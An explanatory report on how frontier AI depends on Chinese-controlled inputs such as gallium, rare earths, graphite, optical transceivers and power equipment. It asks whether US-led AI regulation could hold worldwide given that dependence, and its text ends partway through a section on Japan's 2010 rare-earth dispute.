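# Frontier AI's dependence on Chinese supply chains, and whether US-led AI regulation could hold worldwide

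## What would a US-led AI regime be, and why do supply chains matter to it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. American companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead that work, so American law applies directly to the leading developers. A US-led AI regime would be a set of rules on frontier AI that the United States adopts first and that others follow because they are forced to, because they benefit, or because they agree. By mid-2026 only pieces of one existed. Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration was restricting some frontier models and releasing others selectively, with few clear rules. Meanwhile, employees of AI companies were asking for a way to slow development with international coordination.

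Supply chains matter because frontier models run in data centres that use equipment from US allies and China as well as from the United States. A government that can withhold a part others need can ask for something in return for supplying it, such as a change in the rules. The United States also has this leverage over China, which needs chips and machines that American and allied firms make.

### From refinery to model

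The supply chain for a frontier model starts with metal refineries, which turn ore or the by-products of other industries into usable material. Gallium, for instance, has no deposits of its own (Akimitsu 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*), so producers recover it while processing aluminium ore. Toolmakers build the machines that print, etch and coat silicon wafers. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, uses those machines to produce processors. A packaging plant then joins the processors to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle.

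Assemblers then mount the packaged chips in servers. Optical transceivers, small modules that turn electrical signals into light and back, link the servers so that thousands of chips can work on one model. Transformers lower the grid's voltage to a level the data center can use, switchgear routes the current and isolates faults, and batteries supply power during interruptions. A developer can then train a model and sell access to it.

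Akimitsu and a Rhodium Group report, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), together identify who controls most of these steps.

| Step | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Refined minerals | Chinese refiners, for most of the metals that matter here |
| Chipmaking tools | Dutch, Japanese and American firms; the Dutch firm ASML alone for the most advanced printing machines |
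| Chip design | American firms, with Nvidia far ahead in AI chips |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC of Taiwan, at the leading edge |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC |
| Servers | Assemblers outside China, many of them in Taiwan |
| Optical transceivers | Chinese firms lead |
| Power equipment | China is the largest manufacturer |
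| Data centres | American hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centres, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft |
| Models | American developers at the frontier, with Chinese ones close behind |

Server assembly shows that a supply chain can move. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, by the trade advocacy group Coalition for Prosperous America, reports that American buyers now get little finished computing hardware from China, although they still import more than 95 percent of their servers. Power equipment has not moved to the same extent. Zhou's *US AI expansion hit by power shortages* says China is still the top producer of the electrical gear that data centres need, and China Money Network's *U.S. Data Center Vulnerabilities Exposed Amid Chinese Power Equipment Reliance* (2026) reports that American hyperscalers rely on Chinese firms for transformers, switchgear,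 batteries and optical parts.

Several of the minerals cost almost nothing next to the products that contain them, and it would be easy to conclude that they hardly matter. Akimitsu explains why they do. Let θ be an input's share of a product's unit cost C, and p the input's price. Then

∂ln C / ∂ln p = θ,

which means that a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the unit cost by θ percent. If an input makes up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price adds about 0.1 percent. A Chinese price rise on gallium would therefore do little harm. A refusal to sell could do a great deal, because without the metal the factory cannot make the chip at any price. The argument fits minerals better than it fits transformers. Companies such as Hitachi Energy and Siemens Energy also make grid equipment and are expanding in the United States, so losing Chinese units would show up largely as higher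 costs and longer waits.

China's gaps are in the middle of the supply chain. Its chipmakers still buy most of their tools from foreign firms, which also service the machines and supply spare parts. American export controls (rules that forbid sending a good, technology or service abroad without a licence) keep the best chips and tools from Chinese firms, which leaves the country's AI developers short of computing power. Goujon and colleagues report that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that the gap with the United States lay primarily in computing resources.

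The two dependencies are also linked, because the allied machines that Chinese chipmakers want depend on Chinese material. Chipmaking tools contain strong magnets made with rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and China dominates both rare-earth refining and magnet production. Germanium, another metal that comes mostly from China, goes into the glass cores of the fibre-optic cables that AI data centres use in huge quantities.

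China's strengths are on its own territory and under one government, but the so-called American lead in chips is shared by a group of countries, and the United States needs Dutch, Japanese, Taiwanese and South Korean firms to keep it. Goujon and colleagues call China the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across the whole chain.

### Weaponised interdependence

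A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain where buyers depend on one or a few suppliers they cannot quickly replace. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) gave the standard account of how states turn chokepoints into power, a practice they called weaponised interdependence.

Farrell and Newman argue that over time most traffic in a network comes to run through a few hubs, because newcomers tend to connect to members that already have many connections and large intermediaries are often cheaper to use than small ones. Companies build these hubs for profit, but the government of the country where a hub sits can use it in two ways. It can shut an adversary out, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else.

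To use a hub on its territory, a government needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub's owners. Where several states share the hubs, they may have to act together. Farrell and Newman give two examples. SWIFT, based near Brussels, carries the payment messages of nearly all large banks. The United States and its European allies could obtain its data and cut other countries off from it, so long as they agreed with each other. Much internet traffic passed through hubs under American jurisdiction, and the United States could collect information from them without asking its allies, but it had no domestic institutions that could order another country disconnected.

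China meets both conditions in minerals. The refineries are on its soil, and it has built a licensing system over the past few years. In October 2025 its Commerce Ministry announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export products in which Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1 percent. Such a rule is extraterritorial, meaning that a state uses it to claim authority over goods or conduct in other countries. Goujon and colleagues doubt that anyone could enforce it everywhere, but think the threat of using it on chosen targets might be enough. Licensing also gives China some of the panopticon effect, because applicants usually have to state what they are buying and for whom.

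The United States meets the conditions only in part. It has long experience with export controls and has authority over Nvidia, the chip-design software companies, the hyperscalers and the American toolmakers. But ASML, the Japanese toolmakers, the leading foundry and two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are foreign. To close those chokepoints, Washington has to persuade allied governments or assert extraterritorial authority over the companies.

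Farrell and Newman exclude from their theory commodities that many suppliers sell and that need no shared infrastructure, which seems to describe most raw materials. Rare earths and gallium come close to fitting the theory because their refining is concentrated. This concentration appears to be man-made, since in Akimitsu's data the ore for every mineral with reported reserves is spread across more countries than the refining. Other countries could therefore build their own refineries, but not quickly, and Farrell and Newman claim only that such structures resist change in the short to medium term.

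In 2019 the theory was mostly about American power, but Farrell has since changed the emphasis. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, he summarises a later essay in which he and Newman argue that the United States must adapt to no longer being the only country holding chokepoints. He also told the *New York Times* that the United States and China had entered "a much more delicate stage of mutual interdependence".

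### What the rules could be, and what it means for them to hold

Some American rules would apply to companies in the United States, and might require developers to test a model before releasing it, report accidents, or limit how fast they build stronger systems. The government could enforce these rules through ordinary jurisdiction, because the companies have offices, staff and bank accounts in the country and a regulator can fine them.

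Trade controls restrict who abroad may buy American chips, tools, software or access to a model, and the extraterritorial ones extend to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. They can also restrict use within the US, which blurs the line between trade controls and domestic duties. In mid-2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Goujon and colleagues note that the Fable 5 shutdown affected all users, so a rule aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans.

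International agreements bind only the governments or companies that accept them. The most ambitious proposals concern pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast more capable systems are developed. Anthropic, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, says a meaningful slowdown would need leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends a more modest start, with Washington using its AI dialogue with Beijing to draft joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. Agreements can also cover supply alone. Pax Silica, whose members met in Washington in June 2026, aims to strengthen AI supply chains among participating countries (Seth, 2026, *Can the US and its allies break China’s grip on rare earths*).

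Saying that such rules would hold could mean that the United States can enforce them on companies at home, that it can enforce them on people and companies abroad, or that other countries would follow them without being forced. Chinese supply affects each of these differently.

Dependence on Chinese supply chains affects regulation within the United States only indirectly. A shortage of Chinese transformers would not stop a regulator from fining a developer that skipped a safety test, and Beijing has little obvious reason to use its leverage to prevent American safety tests. A shortage could still change the politics, since companies short of equipment might argue that they cannot bear further burdens, though slower construction would also make a limit on growth less restrictive for them.

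Enforcement abroad is more exposed, because trade controls hurt China and give it a motive to retaliate. *China Pauses Some Rare Earth Export Curbs While Retaining Levers of Control* (2025), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, reports that in November 2025 China delayed some of its new rare earth controls by a year after Washington promised to suspend a rule extending US export controls to subsidiaries of sanctioned Chinese firms. This precedent was a bargain over trade controls, so it is weak evidence about what China could do to a safety law.

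Willing compliance depends on governments that also depend on China. American allies buy the same minerals and magnets, and some may avoid joining a rule that could provoke Chinese retaliation. Their dependence can also push them towards Washington, which is the premise of Pax Silica. If the rule is an agreement that China must sign, Beijing can refuse without cutting off any supplies, and its control of those supplies gives it extra bargaining power.

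### Two opposed claims

China would need more than power over supplies to veto American AI policy by withholding inputs, as some believe it can. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, described that power in the strongest terms when China announced the October 2025 rules, which he said let it shut any country out of the modern economy (Fortune, 2025). For a veto, American buyers must also be unable to replace the inputs or draw them from stocks in time. China must be willing to accept the lost sales and any American retaliation; within a day of China's announcement, President Trump announced an additional 100 percent tariff and limits on software exports. And the American government must care more about the supplies than about the AI rule in question, which will vary a good deal from rule to rule.

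The contrary view is that American control of computing lets Washington set rules for everyone. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest because it competes with Chinese developers, argues a version of this in *2028* (2026). It says an American lead of 12 to 24 months may be possible if the United States tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from copying the abilities of American models, and that in that world "democracies set the rules and norms around AI". It adds that talks with China on safety have the best prospects when the American lead is large.

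The weakest part of the argument is the inference that others will obey the United States because it has the best models. Goujon and colleagues criticise the assumption in American policy that governments will readily trade sovereignty for access to technology that Washington controls. They report that the sudden loss of Fable 5 made open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, more attractive abroad because no one can revoke access to them. The argument also depends on continued cooperation from allied firms in the middle of the supply chain, which the United States can influence but not control.

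Both claims also depend on how long a chokepoint lasts once a government has used it. Chinese mineral controls have given other countries a reason to pay for refineries, just as American chip controls have given China a reason to build its own chipmaking tools. Observers disagree about how far China has got. Goujon and colleagues see momentum shifting to Chinese toolmakers, whose sales in China have been growing while the leading foreign firms' sales there have slipped. Anthropic sees little evidence that China's efforts will challenge American and allied leadership in advanced computing.

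## Which Chinese inputs does frontier AI depend on, and how heavily?

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, ranks raw materials by how exposed their buyers are to a loss of supply. Its most exposed group includes gallium, the rare earths in magnets, yttrium, graphite, tungsten and germanium. Frontier AI needs all six, whether for data-centre equipment, chip factories or power plants, and China is the largest producer of each. Chinese firms also lead in several finished parts, including optical transceivers and batteries.

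Estimates of this dependence vary with what one counts. China's share of world output can be very different from its share of American imports, and neither share measures how long buyers would need to find another supplier.

### Measuring concentration

Economists often summarise the shares in a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. They square each supplier's share, add up the squares and multiply by 10,000:

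HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is supplier i's share of the market, written as a fraction. A monopoly scores 10,000. A supplier with 90 percent of a market contributes 10,000 × 0.9² = 8,100 points. The remaining 10 percent adds at most 100 points, if a single rival holds all of it, and only 10 if ten rivals hold 1 percent each. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, which is about 1.2 for a score of 8,100. American antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

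Akimitsu calculated or collected the index for many steps of the AI supply chain, with values as of July 2026.

| Step | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one company) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three companies together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one company) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
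| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

Akimitsu concludes that concentration is modest among models and cloud providers and severe further back in the chain. The numbers support this, but they count suppliers by country for minerals and by company for everything else. Counting by country gives much higher scores for models and cloud computing. Akimitsu's own index for the nationality of frontier-model developers is about 5,500 for 2026, based on a partial year. The three largest cloud providers are all American and have a combined share of 63%, so a country-level index for cloud computing would be at least 10,000 × 0.63², or about 3,970. China still has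 a stronger position in gallium and rare earths than the US has in cloud computing, but the gap is smaller than it appears in the table. The figure for model use is also rough, because it comes from a single platform, OpenRouter, which routes requests to different models.

Akimitsu's other main finding is that refining is more concentrated than mining. China mines 69 percent of the world's rare earths and processes 90 percent. It mines 78 percent of the world's graphite and processes 93 percent. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines 73 percent of the world's cobalt, but China refines 79 percent of it. No country mines more than 23 percent of the world's copper, while China refines 48 percent. The US Geological Survey's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026), which surveys 2023 data, is consistent with this. China's share of world reserves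 ranged from 20 percent for zinc to 52 percent, whereas its share of output reached 98 percent for gallium.

Refining has become slightly more concentrated since then, except for rare earths. Across the IEA's other key minerals, the average share of the top refining country rose from 70 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025. According to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026), new American projects and higher Malaysian output reduced the top supplier's share of rare-earth refining from over 90 percent in 2023 to 85 percent in 2025. Squaring the new share gives a score of about 7,200, compared with 8,100 in Akimitsu's table, which uses 2024 data. The IEA projects a share of 70 percent by 2035 if planned projects open on time, which would lower the score to about 4,900, still very high by antitrust standards.

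A more basic limit is that the index measures shares, not how quickly a supply could be replaced. Gallium scores almost as high as ASML's lithography machines, but there are idle gallium plants outside China, while nobody outside ASML has an idle factory for extreme-ultraviolet machines. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), one of the US Geological Survey's annual mineral summaries, estimates that plants outside China could produce about 120,000 kilograms a year. They actually produce about 9,000, and American companies report using about 19,000. Some of the idle capacity is in Russia and Ukraine, and the rest might be slow or expensive to restart.

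A new refinery can also be slow to start up, even when it has enough funding. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) estimates that refining projects cost 20 to more than 150 percent more to build outside the leading producers than inside them, and about 50 percent more to run. Very few firms outside China sell the specialised machinery these projects need. One technique for strengthening rare-earth magnets depends on equipment that only one non-Chinese company supplies, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price. Even with the machines in place, a new plant needs time to reach the purity that chipmakers and magnet makers demand.

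### Materials

**Gallium.** AI processors are silicon chips, so gallium matters mainly for the parts around them. Optical links use lasers and light detectors made with gallium arsenide, and servers use compact power-conversion chips made with gallium nitride. Integrated circuits account for 73 percent of American gallium consumption and optical devices for 26 percent, according to Schnebele. The IEA expects that data centres could need up to a tenth of today's supply by 2030.

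China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, the low-purity metal that comes from aluminium or zinc plants. The IEA puts China's share of gallium refining at 95 percent. The market is tiny. In 2025 the United States imported an estimated $15 million of gallium metal and another $120 million of gallium arsenide wafers.

Gallium's substitutes vary by part. Indium phosphide can replace gallium arsenide in some infrared lasers, and silicon-germanium is replacing it in some transistors. Power supplies can go back to silicon, though they would be larger and less efficient. Akimitsu lists no substitute material for gallium, which seems too strong for data centres, although Schnebele says many military uses have no effective alternative. More gallium could also, in principle, come from elsewhere. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing flows of bauxite and zinc ore could yield five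 times current production if more plants installed recovery equipment.

**Germanium.** Germanium dioxide raises the refractive index of an optical fibre's glass core, which helps keep light inside it. Fibre optics is the largest American use of germanium, ahead of infrared lenses, solar cells and semiconductors, according to *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026).

There is no reliable figure for China's share. Tolcin calls China the leading producer but gives no percentage, because most producers do not publish their output and available estimates are hard to verify. People often quote about 60 percent of production. A critical minerals report summarised by Business Standard (2025) put China's share of refining capacity above 75 percent. Both figures may be roughly right, because a country can have more capacity than it uses.

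Germanium has no good substitute in fibre. Tolcin lists replacements for it in electronics and infrared lenses but none in fibre, and the IEA also names high-performance fibre as a use with few alternatives. Buyers therefore need germanium from outside China. Fibre makers can do this more easily than lens makers because they buy germanium dioxide and tetrachloride, and the United States gets most of its dioxide from Belgium and Canada. A Canadian refinery recovers germanium from Alaskan zinc ore, and a company in Oklahoma makes tetrachloride from imported and recycled material.

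**Rare earths.** Their most important use is in permanent magnets, which turn a data centre's cooling fans and pumps and move the reading heads of its hard disks. Other rare earths have optical uses. Erbium, for example, amplifies signals in long fibre-optic cables. *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026) lists both lasers and fibre optics among the uses of the heavier elements.

China's share grows at each stage of production. The IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* puts China's 2024 share at 60 percent for mining the four main magnet elements, 91 percent for refining them and 94 percent for making sintered magnets, the strong kind pressed and baked from powder. China's share of sintered magnets was about 50 percent in 2005. The mining figure is lower than Akimitsu's 69 percent because Akimitsu counts all rare earths. Johnston's *Rare Earths* (2026) gives the numbers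 behind the 69 percent, with China mining an estimated 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tons in 2025. The estimate for China equals its official quota for 2024, which leaves out undocumented mining.

Magnet-making is the most concentrated stage, so a new mine in America or Australia could still depend on a Chinese magnet factory. By 2035, according to the IEA, existing and announced plants outside China could refine about two thirds of the expected output of mines outside China, but turn only a third of that output into magnets.

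Akimitsu notes that ferrite, the best-known magnet without rare earths, has roughly a tenth of the strength of a neodymium magnet. A designer could use ferrite in some fans by making the motor bigger, but not in a disk drive, where space is tight. Using less rare earth material has worked better than replacing it. After China restricted exports in 2010, Japan's government and industry worked together to cut demand for rare earths, and the IEA reports that total Japanese demand is now 30 percent lower than it was then. Light rare earths, which are more abundant, can also replace heavy ones in several applications.

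**Yttrium.** Yttrium is also a rare earth, but its most important link to AI is through electricity. Many local grids cannot supply a large AI data centre, so developers are building their own gas-fired power plants. Bazilian, Matisek and Amoah (2026), in *The Hidden Supply Chain Risk in AI*, call the resulting scramble for gas turbines the biggest consequence of the AI buildout. The gas inside a modern turbine is hotter than its metal blades can withstand, so a ceramic coating protects them. This coating is usually zirconium oxide, which needs a little yttrium oxide to stop it cracking as it heats and cools.

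The United States imports all its yttrium. *Yttrium* (Johnston, 2026) reports that China produced most of the world's supply in 2025, with a significant part coming from Burma, and that no fully commercial American plant could separate or refine it. The oxide cost about $9 a kilogram on average in 2025, so its price barely affects the cost of a turbine. Calcium or magnesium oxide can replace it in the ceramic, but the result is generally less tough, a serious drawback in a part that is repeatedly heated and cooled. Production outside China has begun to grow. In April 2026, USA Rare Earth announced that its British subsidiary had started commercial production of yttrium metal (Mishra, 2026, *USA Rare Earth produces initial yttrium metal*).

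AI accounts for only part of the demand for turbines, and data centres that draw on the existing grid do not need new ones. Dependence on Chinese inputs for turbines therefore mostly affects how fast developers can add power.

**Tungsten.** Chipmakers use tungsten for the tiny plugs that connect transistors to the wiring above them. It is also the main ingredient of the very hard carbide drills that make holes in circuit boards. According to *Tungsten* (Saloum, 2026), about 60 percent of the tungsten used in the United States goes into carbide parts for cutting or resisting wear, mostly in construction, metalworking, mining and drilling.

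China mined about 67,000 of the world's 85,000 tons of tungsten in 2025, or 79 percent. Substitutes for tungsten carbide include other carbides, ceramics and tool steels, but Saloum writes that most of them only reduce the amount of tungsten used. Akimitsu names tungsten and rare-earth processing as the two cases in which neither geology nor substitution eases the dependence. The evidence of dependence is weaker for tungsten than for rare earths, because Akimitsu has no figure for how concentrated tungsten refining is, and the metal is easier to recycle than rare-earth magnets. The price-reporting firm Shanghai Metals Market (SMM, 2026) estimates that scrap already supplies about a third of the market.

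New mines are opening too, but they are small. A deposit in Kazakhstan produced 2,400 tons in 2025, its first year. In South Korea, the Sangdong mine returned to production in March 2026 after more than thirty years. Industrial Info puts its initial output at roughly 2,300 tonnes of concentrate a year. Even if the concentrate were pure metal, that would be less than 3 percent of world mine output.

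**Graphite.** Graphite forms the anode, or negative electrode, of most lithium-ion batteries, which data centres use for backup power. *Graphite (Natural)* (Stewart, 2026) puts China's share of natural graphite production at 82 percent in its text, but its production figures give 78 percent. The difference matters little because battery makers need purified graphite, and China does 93 percent of the processing.

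Synthetic graphite, made from petroleum coke, is an obvious substitute for mined graphite. But battery makers that switch to it still depend on China, which accounts for 91 to 94 percent of battery-grade synthetic graphite, according to figures Akimitsu cites. Making it takes a lot of electricity, so producers build plants where power is cheap.

### Manufactured parts

**Optical transceivers.** Every rack in a modern AI cluster needs transceivers, which sit at each end of a fibre link. Published estimates of the Chinese share differ, partly because they measure different things. *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an estimate from the research firm Counterpoint of nearly two thirds of global supply, apparently counted in modules. *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026) gives 56 percent, which it describes both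 as market share and as a share of manufacturing capacity. A figure of about 60 percent of revenue also circulates, but its origin is unclear.

These numbers are compatible. If Chinese firms sold two thirds of all modules but took 60 percent of the revenue, their average module would cost about three quarters as much as a competitor's. Their share of capacity could be lower than their share of sales if their factories were busier. All the figures give China more than half of the market, but none covers only the fastest modules, which AI clusters need most. Stanciuc also cites the market researcher LightCounting, which ranks seven Chinese companies in the top ten.

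Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, the two biggest Chinese makers, also produce modules in Thailand, so a module from a Chinese company isn't necessarily made in China. Chinese modules also contain foreign parts. The signal-processing chips in the fastest ones come mostly from the American companies Broadcom and Marvell, and many of the lasers come from American and Japanese suppliers. A Chinese module maker that lost access to these parts would have trouble building its best products, so the dependence is mutual. Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint, argues that nobody can neatly divide this market by geography, and that the Chinese firms' main strength is producing at scale.

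The nearest substitute is a module from a non-Chinese maker such as Coherent or Lumentum, both American. Copper cables can replace optical links over a few metres. A newer design, co-packaged optics, puts the optical components in the same package as the network switch chip. This reduces the need for separate modules but still requires lasers and fibre.

**Circuit boards.** A printed circuit board holds chips in place and carries power and signals between them through layers of copper. Boards for AI servers are harder to make than most because they have many layers and must carry very fast signals with little loss. China is the largest producer of circuit boards, but its total includes boards for phones, cars and household appliances, so it is a limited guide to how much AI servers depend on China. There is no substitute for the board itself, but Taiwanese, Japanese and South Korean companies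 also make advanced ones, sometimes at factories in China.

China leads in making transformers and switchgear, but its share of the equipment American data centres use is hard to estimate. Transformers range from small units inside a building to machines weighing hundreds of tons, and a manufacturer of one size cannot necessarily make another. Much of China's output also goes to its own grid, the world's largest. Established makers outside China are an alternative, but they have little spare capacity. The IEA found that order backlogs at selected transformer manufacturers grew between 2020 and 2024.

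Materials make up a larger share of the price of transformers and power cables than of chips. Copper accounts for 10 to 15 percent, according to the IEA, and China refines nearly half the world's copper. Manufacturers can use aluminium for some windings and cables, but it conducts only about 60 percent as well, so the parts are bulkier. Unlike gallium, refined copper is available from many countries.

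**Batteries.** Data centers use batteries to supply power during an outage until generators start. Batteries can also smooth the sudden changes in demand when thousands of chips start or finish a calculation together. Chinese companies make most of the world's lithium-ion cells.

A buyer of backup batteries can turn to South Korean or Japanese cell makers, or use lead-acid batteries, an older technology that is heavier and wears out sooner. Switching to a different lithium-ion chemistry tends to replace one dependence with another. Lithium iron phosphate cells contain no cobalt and so avoid China's cobalt refineries, but China makes nearly all of them. Non-Chinese cell makers also need materials from China. In October 2025 Beijing announced export controls on cathode materials, graphite anodes and the machines and technology for making batteries, which the IEA describes as key chokepoints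 in the battery supply chain. Planned cathode production outside China would use only about a third of the lithium that mines outside China are due to produce.

### The steps China does not control

China is much weaker in the steps that turn silicon into AI processors. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines print the smallest features on a chip. By Akimitsu's figures, Taiwan fabricates 92 percent of leading-edge logic chips, which do the computing, and a single company supplies about 86 percent of AI processors. High-bandwidth memory looks less concentrated, but none of its three main makers is Chinese.

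Packaging and lithography score about as high on the index as rare earths and gallium, and are probably harder for a new supplier to enter. Refining gallium or rare earths takes skill, but several countries have done it before and stopped because Chinese producers were cheaper. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing primary gallium between 2013 and 2016. Only ASML has sold extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Over a decade, China's position in minerals looks easier to erode than ASML's in lithography, provided that governments are willing to pay for refineries that cannot compete on price.

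### Indirect exposure through allied suppliers

American trade figures understate the dependence on China because a shipment counts as coming from the country that sold it, even if the material in it is Chinese. The summaries by Schnebele, Tolcin, Johnston, Saloum and Stewart give China's share of both direct American imports and world supply. The import shares are averages for 2021 to 2024, and most of the world shares are for 2025.

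| Material | US imports direct from China | China's place in world supply |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium metal | 18% | 99% of primary production |
| Germanium metal and dioxide | 23% | Largest producer; share uncertain |
| Tungsten | 26% | 79% of mining |
| Natural graphite | 46% | 78% of mining; 93% of processing (2024) |
| Yttrium | 70% | Produces most of the supply |
| Rare-earth compounds and metals | 71% | 85% of refining |

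The gap is widest for gallium. Canada was the largest source of American imports, with 28 percent, followed by Japan with 22 percent. Canada is not listed as a producer of primary gallium, and Japan produces only about 3,000 kilograms a year. Much of the gallium they sold probably came from Chinese metal that they purified or from chip factory scrap. Germany, Austria and South Korea together supplied nearly a quarter of American yttrium imports, but Johnston reports that almost all the imported yttrium came from mineral concentrates processed in China.

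In other cases, only part of the supply may depend on China. Belgium supplied 57 percent of American germanium dioxide and received 26 percent of China's exports of germanium metal in 2025. But Belgium also recycles germanium, so it is unclear how much of the dioxide depends on China. Rare-earth products from Japan, Malaysia and Estonia were made from raw materials produced in Australia, China and other countries. It would be wrong to count all of this as hidden Chinese supply, since Malaysia's growing output is one reason China's share of refining has fallen.

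Batteries can depend on Chinese-owned plants abroad as well as on materials from China. In the first eight months of 2025, the United States bought 55 percent of its imported graphite anode material from China, 31 percent from Indonesia and 14 percent from South Korea. South Korea and Indonesia were also the two largest buyers of China's purified spherical graphite, the form of natural graphite used in anodes. Stewart links the rise in exports to Indonesia to a new Chinese-owned plant there. Chinese firms are developing or considering similar plants in Finland, Malaysia, Morocco, Oman and Sweden, which would make American imports look more diverse even though Chinese firms would still own the plants.

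Material inside finished goods is even harder to trace, and the import shares for yttrium and heavy rare earths leave it out. A server from Taiwan counts as Taiwanese even if its fans contain Chinese magnets. The same problem affects chipmaking. Toolmakers coat the inside of etching chambers with yttrium oxide to protect them from the plasma that cuts patterns into silicon, and TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung all need such chambers. Japan and South Korea, which both make chipmaking equipment, were the two largest buyers of Chinese yttrium in 2025.

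In January 2026, the IEA reports, China tightened its controls on exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses. Japanese firms supply chipmaking tools, lasers and battery cells to the rest of the AI supply chain, so a dispute between China and Japan could affect American data centres even though the United States is not a party to it.

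## What would happen to American AI if China cut off supplies?

China has never stopped all supplies to the American AI industry at once. If it did, the shortages would affect data centres under construction long before existing ones. A working data centre does not use up the gallium in its power supplies or the germanium in its fibre, so it can run without new deliveries until its parts wear out. Construction requires many kinds of part, and a single missing kind can delay the rest of the work.

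### Why missing parts matter more than high prices

Under the cost-share rule given earlier, the percentage rise in a product's cost equals the percentage rise in an input's price multiplied by that input's share of the product's cost. This is exact if the manufacturer keeps using the same quantity of the input, and too high if it can use less. Suppose a metal makes up 0.01 percent of the cost of a $300,000 server, and the metal's price triples, a rise of 200 percent. The server's cost then rises by 0.02 percent, or $60.

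Gallium reached a record $1,850 a kilogram outside China in April 2026, more than triple its price at the start of 2025, according to Hart and Funaiole's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*. Even at that price, the roughly 19,000 kilograms that American companies use in a year would cost only about $35 million.

A missing part, by contrast, could leave a whole cluster idle. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a company owns a $10 billion cluster of AI chips and writes it off evenly over four years, or 16 quarters. If the cluster sits idle for three months waiting for one part, the company writes off $10 billion ÷ 16 = $625 million, or nearly $7 million a day, for equipment that did no work. This figure leaves out the revenue the cluster would have earned. It also overstates the loss if the company learns of the shortage early enough to delay buying the chips,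 or can run part of the cluster in the meantime.

A company losing $7 million a day would pay almost any price for the part. In a general shortage, AI companies could therefore outbid most other buyers, and carmakers would probably run short first. Export licensing weakens that advantage, because Chinese officials decide who receives the goods no matter how much a buyer offers.

### What decides the damage

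In *Chained to China*, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, lists six conditions that make a country vulnerable to a supplier. They include a lack of substitutes, a lack of other sellers, slow new production and goods that are hard to store.

Suppose a company needs U units of an input a month, and a cut-off leaves a fraction f of that need unmet. A stock of S units will last S/(fU) months. If a new supplier takes T months to start delivering, the company runs short for about

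T − S/(fU) months.

Buying through third countries lowers f, redesigning the product lowers U, and building new plants faster lowers T. A company with three months' stock, no other source and a 15-month wait for a new supplier would run short for 12 months. If rerouting and recycling could meet three quarters of its needs, the same stock would last 12 months and the shortage would shrink to three. Partial replacements can therefore shorten a shortage considerably, provided the company had a stock to begin with.

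Redesigning a product usually reduces the amount of a material it needs but rarely eliminates it. Akimitsu cites a US Department of Energy estimate that a doubling of the price would cut the heavy rare earths in certain magnets by about 43 percent. Even a large price gap may not make manufacturers switch materials entirely. Copper has cost more than three and a half times as much as aluminium for most of the past five years, yet manufacturers have not made the switch that analysts long expected once copper cost three times as much.

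A late part delays a data centre only if everything else is ready. In the United States, a new power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, according to figures Akimitsu cites, and a new transmission line can take four to eight years. A project still waiting for electricity could therefore lose a year's deliveries of optical transceivers without opening any later, but the same shortage would immediately idle a site that already had power and chips.

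Existing data centres need Chinese inputs mainly for repairs. Transceivers and fans fail, backup batteries age, and the blades of on-site gas turbines need new coatings. Operators can take spares from older machines or switch off a few racks, so computing power would decline gradually. Slower growth could still matter a great deal in a competitive industry. A developer that planned to double its computing power in a year but received only half of the new equipment would end the year with 50 percent more than it started with, but 25 percent less than it had planned.

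Chip factories are more exposed than data centres because they consume materials every day. If China also cut off Taiwan and South Korea, and their factories ran out of an essential material, the supply of new AI chips would slow for every buyer, even if American companies had large stockpiles of their own.

### Japan after 2010

In 2010 a Chinese fishing boat and a Japanese coast guard ship collided near islands that both countries claim. China temporarily cut off rare-earth exports to Japan but never officially called this a ban. Japan, which bought more than 90 percent of its rare earths from China, released the boat's captain. It then set aside 100 billion yen, about $1.2 billion, for foreign mines, stockpiles, recycling and ways to use less rare-earth material.

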